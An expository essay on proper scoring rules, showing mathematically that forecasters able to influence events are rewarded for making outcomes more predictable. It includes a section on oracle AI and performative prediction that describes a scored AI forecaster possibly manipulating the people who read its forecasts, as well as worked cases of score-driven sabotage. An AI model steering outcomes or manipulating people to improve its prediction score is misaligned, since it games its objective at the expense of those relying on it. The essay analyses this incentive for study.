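# Why proper scoring rules reward making outcomes more predictable, not only more likely

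## Scoring rules and the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event

A probability forecast states how likely each possible outcome of a future event is. For example, a meteorologist who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow gives a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to a dry day. Such forecasts now appear in flood warning, renewable energy, epidemiology and financial risk management as well as in weather reports, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Unlike a bare "rain" or "no rain", they show how sure the forecaster is, which people who act on a forecast usually need to know. The forecaster can be a person, a committee or a computer program.

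A probability forecast is harder to grade than a yes or a no. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, she has not clearly made a mistake, since she allowed a 30 per cent chance of a dry day. Meteorologists had argued about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, took up the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wrote that one of the main obstacles was the lack of agreement on a scale of goodness.

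A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the observed outcome into a number. We can learn more about a forecaster from the average score over many forecasts than from a single day's score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe two uses of scoring rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. After the event, scores measure the quality of forecasts, so that an employer can rank and pay forecasters. Before the event, the prospect of a score should make the forecaster careful and honest. Most of what follows depends on the second use, which makes the score an incentive.

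### The log score and the Brier score

Take a yes/no event. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gives to "yes", and let y be the result, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two best-known scoring rules are then:

log score = ln p if the answer is yes, ln(1 − p) if it is no

Brier score = −(p − y)²

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is minus the squared gap between the forecast and the result. Both have a maximum of zero, which a forecaster reaches only by giving probability 1 to the outcome that occurs. The worst possible Brier score is −1, but the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

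If it rains, the forecast of 0.7 for rain gets a log score of ln 0.7, or about −0.357, and a Brier score of −(0.3)², or −0.09. If it stays dry, the log score is ln 0.3, or about −1.204, and the Brier score is −(0.7)², or −0.49. Under both rules, the forecaster scores higher when it rains, which is the outcome she thought more likely.

With the minus signs, a higher score is better, as in Gneiting and Raftery. Much of the recent literature, including Waghmare and Ziegel, drops the signs and treats the score as a penalty to minimise, but the mathematics is the same. Both rules are in everyday use. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are large websites where members of the public forecast world events, and the first grades its users with the Brier score and the second with the log score.

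### Expected score and strict properness

A forecaster chooses her report before she knows the result, so what matters to her is the score she can expect. Let q be the actual chance of "yes". The expected score is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely each is:

expected score = q × (score if yes) + (1 − q) × (score if no)

Suppose that the chance of rain really is 0.7, and compare an honest report with a bolder one and a more timid one.

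| Report | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.25 |

The honest report of 0.7 has the best expected score under both rules. Reporting 0.9 gives a better score when it rains, but the loss on dry days outweighs that gain. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 raises the score by 0.08 on a rainy day (−0.01 instead of −0.09), which adds 0.056 in expectation because the chance of rain is 0.7. On a dry day it lowers the score by 0.32 (−0.81 instead of −0.49), which subtracts 0.096 in expectation because the chance of a dry day is 0.3. The expected score is therefore 0.04 lower than for the honest report. Reporting 0.5 does better on dry days and worse on rainy ones, and its expected Brier score also happens to be 0.04 lower.

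The slope of the expected Brier score with respect to the report p is 2(q − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The expected score therefore rises until p = q and then falls. For the log score the slope is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which has the same sign as 2(q − p) for every p between 0 and 1, so under both rules the best report is q, whatever the value of q.

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if, for every outcome distribution (the actual probabilities of the possible outcomes), the forecast that equals that distribution has a higher expected score than any other. If another forecast can tie for the highest expected score, the rule is merely proper. A rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

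Some natural-looking rules fail even the weaker test. Suppose the weather service pays its forecaster the probability she gave to what happened, which is p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. If she believes the probability of rain is q = 0.7, her expected pay is 0.3 + 0.4p. She expects 0.58 if she reports 0.7 and 0.70 if she reports 1, so to maximize her expected pay she should report 1 whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. The logarithmic and quadratic rules remove this incentive by penalizing misplaced confidence more steeply.

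In practice the forecaster does not know q, so she calculates her expected score from her best judgement of it. A strictly proper rule therefore leads her to report her belief, which will match the actual chance only as well as her information allows.

Even the honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of −0.21, because the event itself is uncertain and no report can remove that part of her expected loss. A colleague in a desert, where the chance of rain is 0.02 every day, would expect about −0.02 for an equally honest forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing forecasters' scores from different places or seasons mixes up how good the forecasts were with how predictable the weather was. Someone ranking weather forecasters can handle this by comparing them on the same set of days. The forecasters themselves have no reason to behave differently, because none of them can make the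 local weather more predictable.

### McCarthy's assumption

All of these calculations hold q constant. The three rows of the table have different reports but the same 0.7 chance of rain, and the calculus likewise varies p while keeping q fixed. So strict properness concerns different forecasts of the same outcome distribution. It does not cover a forecaster whose report or behaviour changes that distribution.

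John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, stated this condition in 1956 in a short paper, *Measures of the value of information*. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the same paper with the first clear statement of what properness means. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) later summarized the paper's set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed. The client's first problem is to get the weatherman to reveal the probabilities he really holds.

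The condition appears among the paper's numbered assumptions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes it: "neither the forecaster nor" the principal "can influence the predicted event". The principal, McCarthy's client, is the person who asks for the forecast and pays for it. It matters that the assumption names both, because a forecaster who takes no other action can still affect an event if the principal acts on her forecast.

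McCarthy looked for a payment that would lead a weatherman to run, at his own expense, the experiments that the client would have chosen. Such experiments change only what the weatherman knows and do not affect the weather. McCarthy also considered a business whose outcome depends entirely on the person under contract. He conjectured that the owner could fully motivate such a contractor only by selling him the business.

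The assumption is very safe for weather. People who hear a forecast of rain may carry umbrellas or postpone a picnic, but this does not affect whether it rains. Boeken and colleagues point out that most later work on scoring rules has kept the assumption, usually without stating it. It is much less safe for forecasts about human affairs.

### Reactions to a published forecast

The assumption can fail because people react to forecasts. If a radio station forecasts heavy traffic on the ring road, some drivers take another route, and the road may turn out to be clear. Researchers call a forecast performative when it changes the chance of the event it is about.

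A response function gives the outcome distribution that would result from each forecast the forecaster might publish. For a yes/no event, it is a function f that maps the published probability p to f(p), the resulting probability of the event.

If f(p) is the probability of the event after people have read the forecast p, then p is a fixed point when f(p) = p. Such a forecast is accurate once its own effect on the outcome is included.

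Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate both ideas with a bank run. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take that number into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The assumed response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

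which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the chance of a run becomes about 0.25, so the forecast was too high. If it publishes 0.7, the chance becomes about 0.72, and the forecast was slightly too low. A forecast of 0.1 would be exactly right, and so would a forecast of 0.9, although for the bank's customers these are very different worlds. In the weather case "report the true probability" was a complete instruction. Here three reports satisfy it.

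There can also be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylised epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the published probability of a large wave exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. Any forecast above one half makes the wave impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain, so every possible forecast is wrong. This happens because the probability of a wave jumps from one to zero as the forecast passes one half. If small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome distribution, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. If every change in the forecast shifts the outcome distribution by at most a fixed fraction (less than one) of that change, there is exactly one.

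Economists knew of these puzzles by 1954. Boeken and colleagues cite papers from that year by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon. Two years later, McCarthy avoided the puzzles by assuming that the forecaster cannot affect the event.

### Other ways of acting on the event

A forecaster can also affect the event without publishing the forecast. Suppose a firm asks each employee for the probability that her own project will be ready by Friday, and pays a bonus based on the Brier score. She can stay late on Thursday or leave a crucial part undone. Either choice changes the chance that the project will be ready, whether or not anyone reads her forecast before Friday. A response function would not capture this influence because it describes only the effects of the forecast itself.

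In obvious cases, some organisations guard against forecasters influencing the outcome, as when a sports league forbids its players to bet on their own matches. In other cases the forecaster's influence is small enough to ignore, or she cares more about her reputation than the bonus. The problem is more serious the more she can affect the event and the more single-mindedly she pursues the score.

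### Oracle AI

The question comes up in research on artificial intelligence because of those two conditions. An oracle AI is a proposed system that only answers questions and takes no other action. The hope is to get useful answers from a very capable system while keeping it from pursuing goals of its own. If the questions ask for predictions, a proper scoring rule is a natural training objective, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, because it rewards accurate probabilities and can be computed mechanically once the outcome is known. Developers already do something close to this when they train large language models to predict text, since the loss they minimise is the log score with its sign reversed. When the text already exists, however, no prediction can change it, so McCarthy's assumption holds.

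The assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the event no longer holds once people read a system's forecasts of events that are still undecided. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and they worry that a sufficiently skilled one could use this to manipulate the people who consult it. One of their remedies is to score the system only on answers that nobody reads. They also give a milder example, in which nobody intends any manipulation. Investors and customers respond to an oracle's forecast of a company's profit, so that the actual profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast will make 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. The forecast that comes true is 10.5, nearly twice what the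 company would have earned without one.

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome, so honest forecasts of different events can have different expected scores, as they did for the meteorologist and her colleague in the desert. This difference does not affect what the forecaster does if she cannot influence the event. If she can, the rule may also reward her for changing it.

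## Expected score as forecast error plus outcome uncertainty

Some of an honest forecaster's expected loss comes from uncertainty in the event itself, as with the meteorologist and her colleague in the desert. Algebra can separate that part from the part that comes from the forecast, whether or not the forecast is honest.

### The Brier score

As before, q is the actual chance of "yes" and p is the probability that the forecaster reports. It is easier to start with the expected loss, which is the expected score without its minus sign. The loss is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no, so

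expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying out the brackets gives q − 2pq + qp² + p² − qp². The two terms in qp² cancel, which leaves

expected loss = q − 2pq + p²

Subtracting q² from the first term and adding it to the others does not change the total:

expected loss = (q − q²) + (q² − 2pq + p²) = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

With the minus sign restored, this is

expected Brier score = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

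The term (p − q)² is the forecast error, the extra expected loss from reporting p when the chance is q. It is zero for the honest report, p = q, and positive for every other. The term q(1 − q) is the outcome uncertainty, the expected loss that remains even when p = q. It does not depend on p, so a forecaster who controls only her report cannot change it.

The formula shows why reports of 0.5 and 0.9 had the same expected Brier score in the earlier example, where the chance of rain was 0.7. Both reports miss that chance by 0.2, so both add (0.2)², or 0.04, to the unavoidable 0.21.

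### The log score

The expected log score of a report p is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The same trick works here. Add the honest forecaster's expected score, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), subtract it again, and use the fact that ln q − ln p = ln(q/p). The result is

expected log score = −H − D

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Under the log score, the outcome uncertainty is H, the Shannon entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. The forecast error is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the report is from the actual chance.

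A square obviously cannot be negative, but it takes a short argument to show the same for D. The logarithm satisfies ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Turning the fractions in D upside down reverses its sign, so

−D = q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + ((1 − p) − (1 − q)) = 0

Hence D is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only when p = q.

With q = 0.7 and a report of 0.9, the entropy is 0.611 and the divergence is 0.154, which add up to the expected loss of 0.765 found earlier. Unlike the Brier score's forecast error, the divergence changes if the report and the actual chance are swapped. With a report of 0.7 and an actual chance of 0.9, it is 0.116.

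Statisticians make the same split for every proper scoring rule. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a rule's entropy as the expected loss of an honest report, and its divergence as the expected loss of any report minus that entropy. With these definitions, the split holds for any scoring rule, proper or not. If the rule is proper, the divergence is never negative, and if it is strictly proper, the divergence is zero only for the honest report.

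### The argument for an incentive

So long as q is fixed, the outcome uncertainty is a constant and has no effect on what the forecaster should do. Now suppose that the following are all true:

1. The forecaster maximises her expected score.
2. She can choose her report.
3. She can affect the outcome distribution.

Because the rule is strictly proper, a forecaster who can influence the outcome does best to report the distribution she brings about. Her forecast error is then zero, and her expected score is minus the outcome uncertainty. She therefore maximizes her expected score by bringing about the least uncertain distribution within her reach and reporting it truthfully, so a guarantee of honesty would not remove the incentive to make outcomes more predictable.

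Each premise may fail. A forecaster may not be maximising her expected score, and Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that adjust an AI system's forecast while treating the outcome distribution as given. She may be unable to choose her report separately from the distribution, because a published forecast can affect the outcome, and then her highest-scoring report is often not honest. And for many events, such as tomorrow's weather, she has no influence or would lose more by using it than she could gain.

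Where the premises hold, the gain from a more predictable outcome can outweigh the gain from an accurate forecast. A forecaster who reports 0.8 when the chance is 0.9 has an expected Brier score of −0.09 − 0.01 = −0.10, while one who correctly reports a 0.7 chance has an expected score of −0.21.

### What an honest forecaster gains from a more predictable event

The table gives the expected score of an honest forecaster for four values of q.

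| Chance of "yes" (q) | Honest log score | Honest Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | −0.0099 |

Both formulas for outcome uncertainty stay the same when q and 1 − q are swapped, so an honest forecaster expects the same score for an event with a 0.1 chance as for one with a 0.9 chance. If she raises an event's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, she gains 0.286 under the log score and 0.12 under the Brier score, and she gains the same amount by lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1. If the event is a successful harvest, the scoring rule gives her no reason to favour success over failure.

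Making an event more likely can also lower the expected score. If its chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, an honest forecaster's expected log score falls from −0.611 to −0.693 and her expected Brier score falls from −0.21 to −0.25. A forecaster who gains from predictability therefore has a reason to oppose a treatment that would raise a patient's chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5. She has nothing against recovery itself, and she would gain if the treatment raised the chance to 0.9.

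How much does she gain from a small change? Moving a little probability from "no" to "yes" means that she receives the score for "yes" slightly more often and the score for "no" slightly less often. The gain per unit of probability moved is therefore the difference between the two scores at her honest report:

log score: ln q − ln(1 − q) = ln(q/(1 − q))

Brier score: −(1 − q)² + q² = 2q − 1

She will also adjust her report a little as q changes, but this has no first-order effect on her expected score because the honest report already maximizes it. Differentiating the honest report's expected score with respect to q gives the same formulas.

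Both derivatives are zero at q = 0.5, positive above it, and negative below it, where the forecaster gains by making "yes" less likely. The gain per unit change in q grows as q moves away from 0.5. Under the Brier score, it is 0.4 at q = 0.7 and 0.8 at q = 0.9, and it never exceeds 1. Under the log score, it is 0.85 at q = 0.7, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99, and it has no upper limit.

A forecaster who can only nudge events will therefore choose one whose probability is already far from 0.5 over one with an even chance. Raising the chance of an event from 0.50 to 0.51 improves the expected Brier score of an honest forecast by 0.0001, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 improves it by 0.0081, or 81 times as much. For the same reason, she gains more by concentrating her influence on one event. Suppose she forecasts ten events, each with an even chance, and can raise their probabilities by a total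 of 0.5. If she adds 0.05 to each, her expected Brier scores improve by a total of 0.025. If she makes one event certain instead, they improve by 0.25.

### How the cost of control decides which outcome she makes certain

Under either the log or the Brier score, correctly forecasting a certain outcome earns the same score whichever outcome it is, so a forecaster who can choose which outcome to make certain will base her choice on how hard each is to bring about. Suppose an employee forecasts whether her own project will be ready by Friday, and her bonus is £1,000 multiplied by one plus her Brier score, so a perfect forecast earns the full £1,000. If the project has a 0.7 chance of being ready and she says so, her expected bonus is £790.

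She can make sure that it is ready by working late on Thursday, which she would pay £150 to avoid. She can also make sure that it is not ready by leaving out a crucial part, which she would pay nothing to avoid. Either way her expected bonus rises by £210, so she gains £60 by working late and £210 by sabotage. On these figures she sabotages the project, reports a probability of zero and collects the whole bonus for a perfect forecast. A real employee would also worry about keeping her job, but the bonus scheme alone gives her no reason to prefer a finished project.

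Sometimes the outcome that costs less to bring about is the one that is already more likely. If each unit of probability costs the same amount c to move, in either direction, then making the event certain gains q(1 − q) under the Brier score and costs c(1 − q), while ruling it out gains the same and costs cq. At q = 0.7, making the event certain is worthwhile if c is below 0.7, and ruling it out is worthwhile only if c is below 0.3. Making it certain is the better choice whatever the value of c, because there is less probability to move. The forecaster will not stop part of the way, because the gain per unit increases as she moves towards certainty while the cost per unit stays constant.

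In practice, I expect the effort required to rise near the end, since the last few sources of doubt are often the hardest to remove. Under the Brier score, the forecaster stops once raising the probability takes effort worth more than 1 point per unit. Under the log score she continues longer, because at q = 0.999 she still gains 6.9 points per unit.

Which outcome she steers towards also depends on whether she can plan ahead. To get from 0.7 to 0.1, an event's probability has to pass through 0.5, so her honest score gets worse before it gets better. A forecaster who makes small changes and keeps those that help will always move towards whichever outcome is already more likely, but one who can compare distant possibilities may choose the unlikely outcome if it is easy enough to bring about.

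### Why no strictly proper rule avoids the incentive

A short proof shows that every strictly proper scoring rule, not only log and Brier, rewards predictability as well as honesty.

Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance of "yes" is q. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls G the expected score function of the rule. If the report is held at 0.7, the scores for "yes" and "no" are constants, so the expected score of that report is a straight line in q. The line meets the graph of G at q = 0.7, where the report is honest. At every other q, an honest report has a strictly higher expected score, so the line is below G.

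Next take two different chances a and b, and let m be the point halfway between them. On its straight line, the report m has an expected score at chance m equal to the average of its expected scores at a and b. Honest reports would score more at both a and b, so

G(m) < ½G(a) + ½G(b)

A function with this property is strictly convex, meaning its graph bends upwards everywhere. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, for example, the honest Brier score at the midpoint is −0.21, which is lower than −0.17, the average of the scores at a and b. Waghmare and Ziegel prove the result for any weighted average and any number of outcomes. They work with losses, so their curve bends downwards.

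Every uncertain chance is a weighted average of the two certainties, 1 and 0, with weights q and 1 − q. Therefore

G(q) < q G(1) + (1 − q) G(0)

The right-hand side is an average of G(1) and G(0), so it cannot be larger than both. At least one certain outcome therefore gives a higher honest score than any uncertain chance. The same argument works with fifty outcomes, where the right-hand side is an average of the honest scores for fifty certain outcomes.

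One can read this inequality as describing something the forecaster could do. Suppose she can settle the outcome in advance. She draws lots so that "yes" comes up with probability q, fixes the outcome she drew, and reports it with certainty. To anyone else, neither outcome would be more likely than before, but her expected score would rise to the right-hand side, which is a perfect zero under the log and Brier rules.

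*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) defines a symmetric rule as one that stays the same when the outcomes swap places. Under such a rule, all certain outcomes are equally good, whereas an asymmetric rule can favour one of them. Hudson says the incentive is towards more "extreme" distributions, which is accurate for a yes/no event under a symmetric rule. With three or more outcomes, "extreme" is ambiguous because two symmetric rules can rank the same two distributions differently by uncertainty.

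The log score and the Brier score can disagree about which of two elections is more predictable. Suppose that in one three-candidate election, two candidates each have a 0.5 chance of winning and the third has none, while in another, a favourite has a 0.72 chance and two outsiders have 0.14 each. An honest forecaster's expected log score is −0.693 for the first election and −0.787 for the second. The Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result over all of them, and its outcome uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is the negative of that uncertainty, which is −0.50 for the first election and −0.44 for the second. The two-way tie therefore has the higher expected log score, but the election with a clear favourite has the higher expected Brier score. Under both rules, the expected score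 is higher still when the winner is certain.

### Honesty and predictability come from the same curve

Conversely, any strictly convex curve G between 0 and 1 gives a proper scoring rule. When the forecaster reports p, her score is the height of the tangent to G at p, measured at q = 1 if the answer is yes and at q = 0 if the answer is no. For G(q) = q² − q, the tangent at p has slope 2p − 1, and its heights at q = 1 and q = 0 are −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the Brier score.

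The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that every strictly proper rule with finite scores has this form. According to *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), he deliberately left out the log score because a forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens gets a score of minus infinity. Gneiting and Raftery's more general 2007 theorem covers the log score. The convexity proof above also avoids this problem because the report m lies strictly between a and b, so it never gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

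In this picture, the forecast error is the vertical gap between the curve and a tangent. If the forecaster reports p when the chance is q, her expected score is the height at q of the tangent drawn at p. An honest report would earn the height of the curve at q. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the same geometric reading for losses, with the tangent above the curve.

The gaps at the two edges exactly link the two incentives. A forecaster who knows the answer but still reports q falls short of the honest score by one amount if the answer is yes and by another if it is no. The average of these penalties, weighted by q and 1 − q, is q G(1) + (1 − q) G(0) − G(q). For the Brier score at q = 0.7, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is the outcome uncertainty.

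A proper scoring rule that penalises a forecaster for saying 70 per cent when she knows the answer must also reward her, by the same amount on average, for turning a 70 per cent chance into a known answer. Dividing all the scores by ten makes both incentives ten times smaller without changing their ratio. Making the expected-score curve completely flat removes the reward for predictability, but then all reports have the same expected score and she has no reason to be honest.

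Convexity also means that the newspaper's system would never publish a 0.6 chance of a bank run if it considered only accurate forecasts and picked the one with the highest expected score. The three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, have honest Brier scores of −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09, so the system would be indifferent between 0.1, where the bank will probably survive, and 0.9, where it will probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under a strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the highest expected score.

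### Murphy's decomposition

Meteorologists have long separated the difficulty of the weather from the quality of the forecast. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the average Brier score over many forecasts into three terms, called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In terms of losses, where lower is better,

average loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster covers 100 days. On 50 of them she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it rains on 35. On the other 50 she gives it 0.2, and it rains on 5. Reliability compares each forecast with how often it actually rained on those days, which was 0.7 and 0.1. Both forecasts are off by 0.1, so the term is 0.01. (Despite the name, a smaller value is better.)

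Resolution measures how far apart the groups are. It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the overall frequency was 0.4. Each group's frequency differs from this by 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is the outcome uncertainty for someone who knew only the overall frequency, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The average loss is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, and scoring the 100 days one by one gives the same figure.

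Murphy's uncertainty term is larger than the outcome uncertainty in the identity for a single forecast because it does not depend on what the forecaster knows about each day. In her two groups, the outcome uncertainties are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which average 0.15. This average equals Murphy's uncertainty minus his resolution, so resolution is the part of the climate's uncertainty that her knowledge removes.

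Waghmare and Ziegel describe a version of this split for proper scoring rules in general, and interpret the last term as a measure of the forecasting problem's difficulty. That term depends only on how often the event occurred, which a meteorologist cannot change, so someone judging her skill can use just the other two terms.

For a forecaster who can affect the event, uncertainty may be the easiest of the three terms to improve. Suppose she could hold rain down to 10 days in every 100 and announced a 10 per cent chance every morning. Her reliability term would be zero, which is perfect, and her resolution would also be zero, since she never distinguishes one day from another. Uncertainty would fall to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so her average loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones but leaves the weather alone.

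## Making the outcome predictable versus making the forecast come true

The forecaster who holds rain down to 10 days in 100 and announces a 10 per cent chance every morning makes the weather more predictable and also makes her announcement correct. These are different aims, although they are easily confused under the name "self-fulfilling prophecy", and a forecaster who pursues one will sometimes have to work against the other.

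### Two definitions

The expected score has two parts, outcome uncertainty and forecast error. Making the outcome predictable reduces the first, and making the forecast come true reduces the second. As before, q is the chance of "yes" and p is the forecast.

Predictability-seeking means influencing the world to make the outcome less uncertain, without aiming for a particular outcome. For a yes/no event under a symmetric scoring rule, this means moving the event's probability q away from 0.5 in either direction. The definition doesn't depend on the forecast, so a person could seek predictability before making one.

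Forecast-fulfilling means influencing the world so that it matches a given forecast. For a yes/no event, this means moving the event's actual chance q towards the forecast p, which reduces the forecast error. It requires an existing forecast as a target, and certainty has no special value. If the forecast is 0.5, forecast-fulfilling means bringing the chance to 0.5.

Making an outcome more predictable and making a forecast come true can each happen without the other. Suppose an official forecasts an even match between a strong team and a weak one, then gives the weak team a head start that makes the match even. She has made her forecast come true by adding uncertainty. Suppose instead that she correctly gave the strong team a 0.7 chance, then bribed the referee to guarantee that team's win. This removes all the uncertainty but makes her forecast wrong, raising its Brier forecast error from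 0 to 0.09.

Forecast-fulfilling is something a forecaster does, which is different from a forecast being self-fulfilling. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast self-fulfilling if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes once she has made it. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow meets this definition, although nobody's influence makes it true. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an incentive to bring about low-entropy fixed points undesirable even when the forecasts are approximately accurate, so in their view an accurate forecaster may still have influenced the outcome.

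### When the forecast can no longer change

Which way a forecaster pushes the world depends on whether she has already committed herself. Suppose she has submitted a forecast of 0.7 and cannot revise it, but can still influence the event. Her expected log score is

q ln 0.7 + (1 − q) ln 0.3 = ln 0.3 + q ln(0.7/0.3)

Because p is now constant, her expected score is a straight line in q with slope ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. Every extra 0.1 of probability on "yes" therefore raises her expected score by about 0.0847, wherever she starts. The table splits the expected score at four points on the line.

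| Chance of "yes" (q) | Outcome uncertainty | Forecast error | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | −1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

If she raises q from 0.2 to 0.5, her expected score improves by 0.25 even though the event becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss, because the forecast error falls by 0.45 while the outcome uncertainty rises by only 0.19. If she raises q from 0.7 to 1, her expected score again improves by 0.25, but this time because the outcome uncertainty falls by 0.61 while the forecast error rises from 0 to only 0.36.

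Neither definition fully describes what she wants. A forecaster who aimed only to match her forecast would stop at 0.7, and one who aimed only at predictability would push a chance of 0.2 down to zero. This forecaster pushes the chance up to 1, because she scores ln 0.7 whenever the answer is "yes" and ln 0.3 whenever it is "no". In everyday speech, a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain "comes true" when it rains, and in that loose sense she wants her forecast to come true. Her average score would be lower if it rained on exactly 70 per cent of such days than if it rained on all of them.

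Under the Brier score, the line has a slope of 2p − 1, which is 0.4 for a forecast of 0.7. Under both rules, the slope is negative when the forecast is below 0.5, so the forecaster makes the event less likely.

At p = 0.5 the slope is zero. A forecaster committed to 0.5 gets a log score of −0.693 whatever happens, so she has no incentive to influence the outcome. If she could revise her forecast, making the event certain would raise her score by 0.693.

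Revision also turns the gain in the earlier example into a loss. If she can rewrite her forecast at any time, raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers her expected score by 0.19, whereas it raised her expected score by 0.25 when her forecast was fixed at 0.7. Her expected score would be highest if the event were certain to happen or certain not to happen.

When the employee with the Friday deadline could choose her forecast freely, and her bonus was £1,000 multiplied by one plus her Brier score, she did best by sabotaging her own project. Now suppose she handed in a forecast of 0.7 on Monday, before she had thought about influencing anything. Her bonus will be £910 if the project is ready and £510 if it is not. Sabotage would reduce her expected bonus from £790 to £510. Working late would raise it to £910, but the £120 gain is less than the £150 she would pay to avoid a late night, so she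 does neither.

Collecting forecasts early solves the problem only if the employee does not look ahead. If she already knows on Monday that she could leave out the crucial part on Thursday, she can report a probability of zero, leave that part out and collect the full £1,000. Once she has reported zero, sabotage is also her best choice on Thursday, because a finished project would earn her nothing. She is seeking predictability when she picks the forecast on Monday, but by Thursday she is only making that forecast come true.

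### Forecasting one's own actions

People often forecast things that are entirely up to them, such as when they will arrive or how much they will spend. Oka, Todo, Sakurai and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied such forecasts by crowd workers, who might tell a company in advance when they will photograph a place. They assumed that a worker's preferences also depend on an outside event she cannot control, such as the weather. They found that strictly proper scoring rules are the ones that make the worker's best declaration self-fulfilling, meaning that she declares a distribution over her own actions and later acts in accordance with it.

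The declaration is accurate, but the payment may have changed what she does. Suppose a worker must say this evening whether she will take tomorrow's photograph in the morning or the afternoon. She prefers the afternoon unless it is going to rain then. The chance of afternoon rain is 0.4, and she will know at breakfast whether it is coming. Going at the time that suits the weather is worth 30 pence to her. The company pays her £1 times one plus her Brier score.

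If she plans to follow the weather, she declares a 0.6 chance of going in the afternoon. Her expected bonus is 76 pence, and going at a time that suits her is worth another 30 pence, so she expects £1.06. If she instead declares that she will certainly go in the afternoon, and does so whatever the weather, she collects the full £1 bonus. The afternoon suits her on three days out of five, which is worth 18 pence on average, so she expects £1.18. The company gets a perfect forecast, but on two days in five it gets a photograph taken in the rain.

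She would follow the weather only if doing so were worth more than 60 pence. Her forecast is equally honest and matches her conduct under either plan, so the whole 12 pence difference comes from predictability. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payments that do not reward forecasters for harmful actions of this kind.

### Leap and Promotion

The photographer can choose among several accurate declarations. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves devised two cases that push this freedom to opposite extremes. They concern a person's credence, her degree of belief in a proposition, rather than an announced forecast, but the arithmetic is the same if one scores the credence as a forecast.

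In *Leap*, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm and is trying to find the courage to jump. Confidence helps him, to the point that if his credence in success is x, his chance of success is x. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. His expected Brier loss is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)[(1 − x) + x] = x(1 − x)

The forecast error is zero at every credence, so the loss comes entirely from uncertainty about the outcome. The loss is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, and it reaches zero only at 0 and 1. Bob cannot use accuracy to choose between credences, because they are all accurate. The scoring rule still ranks them, and it gives him a perfect score if he is certain that he will succeed and does, or certain that he will fall and does.

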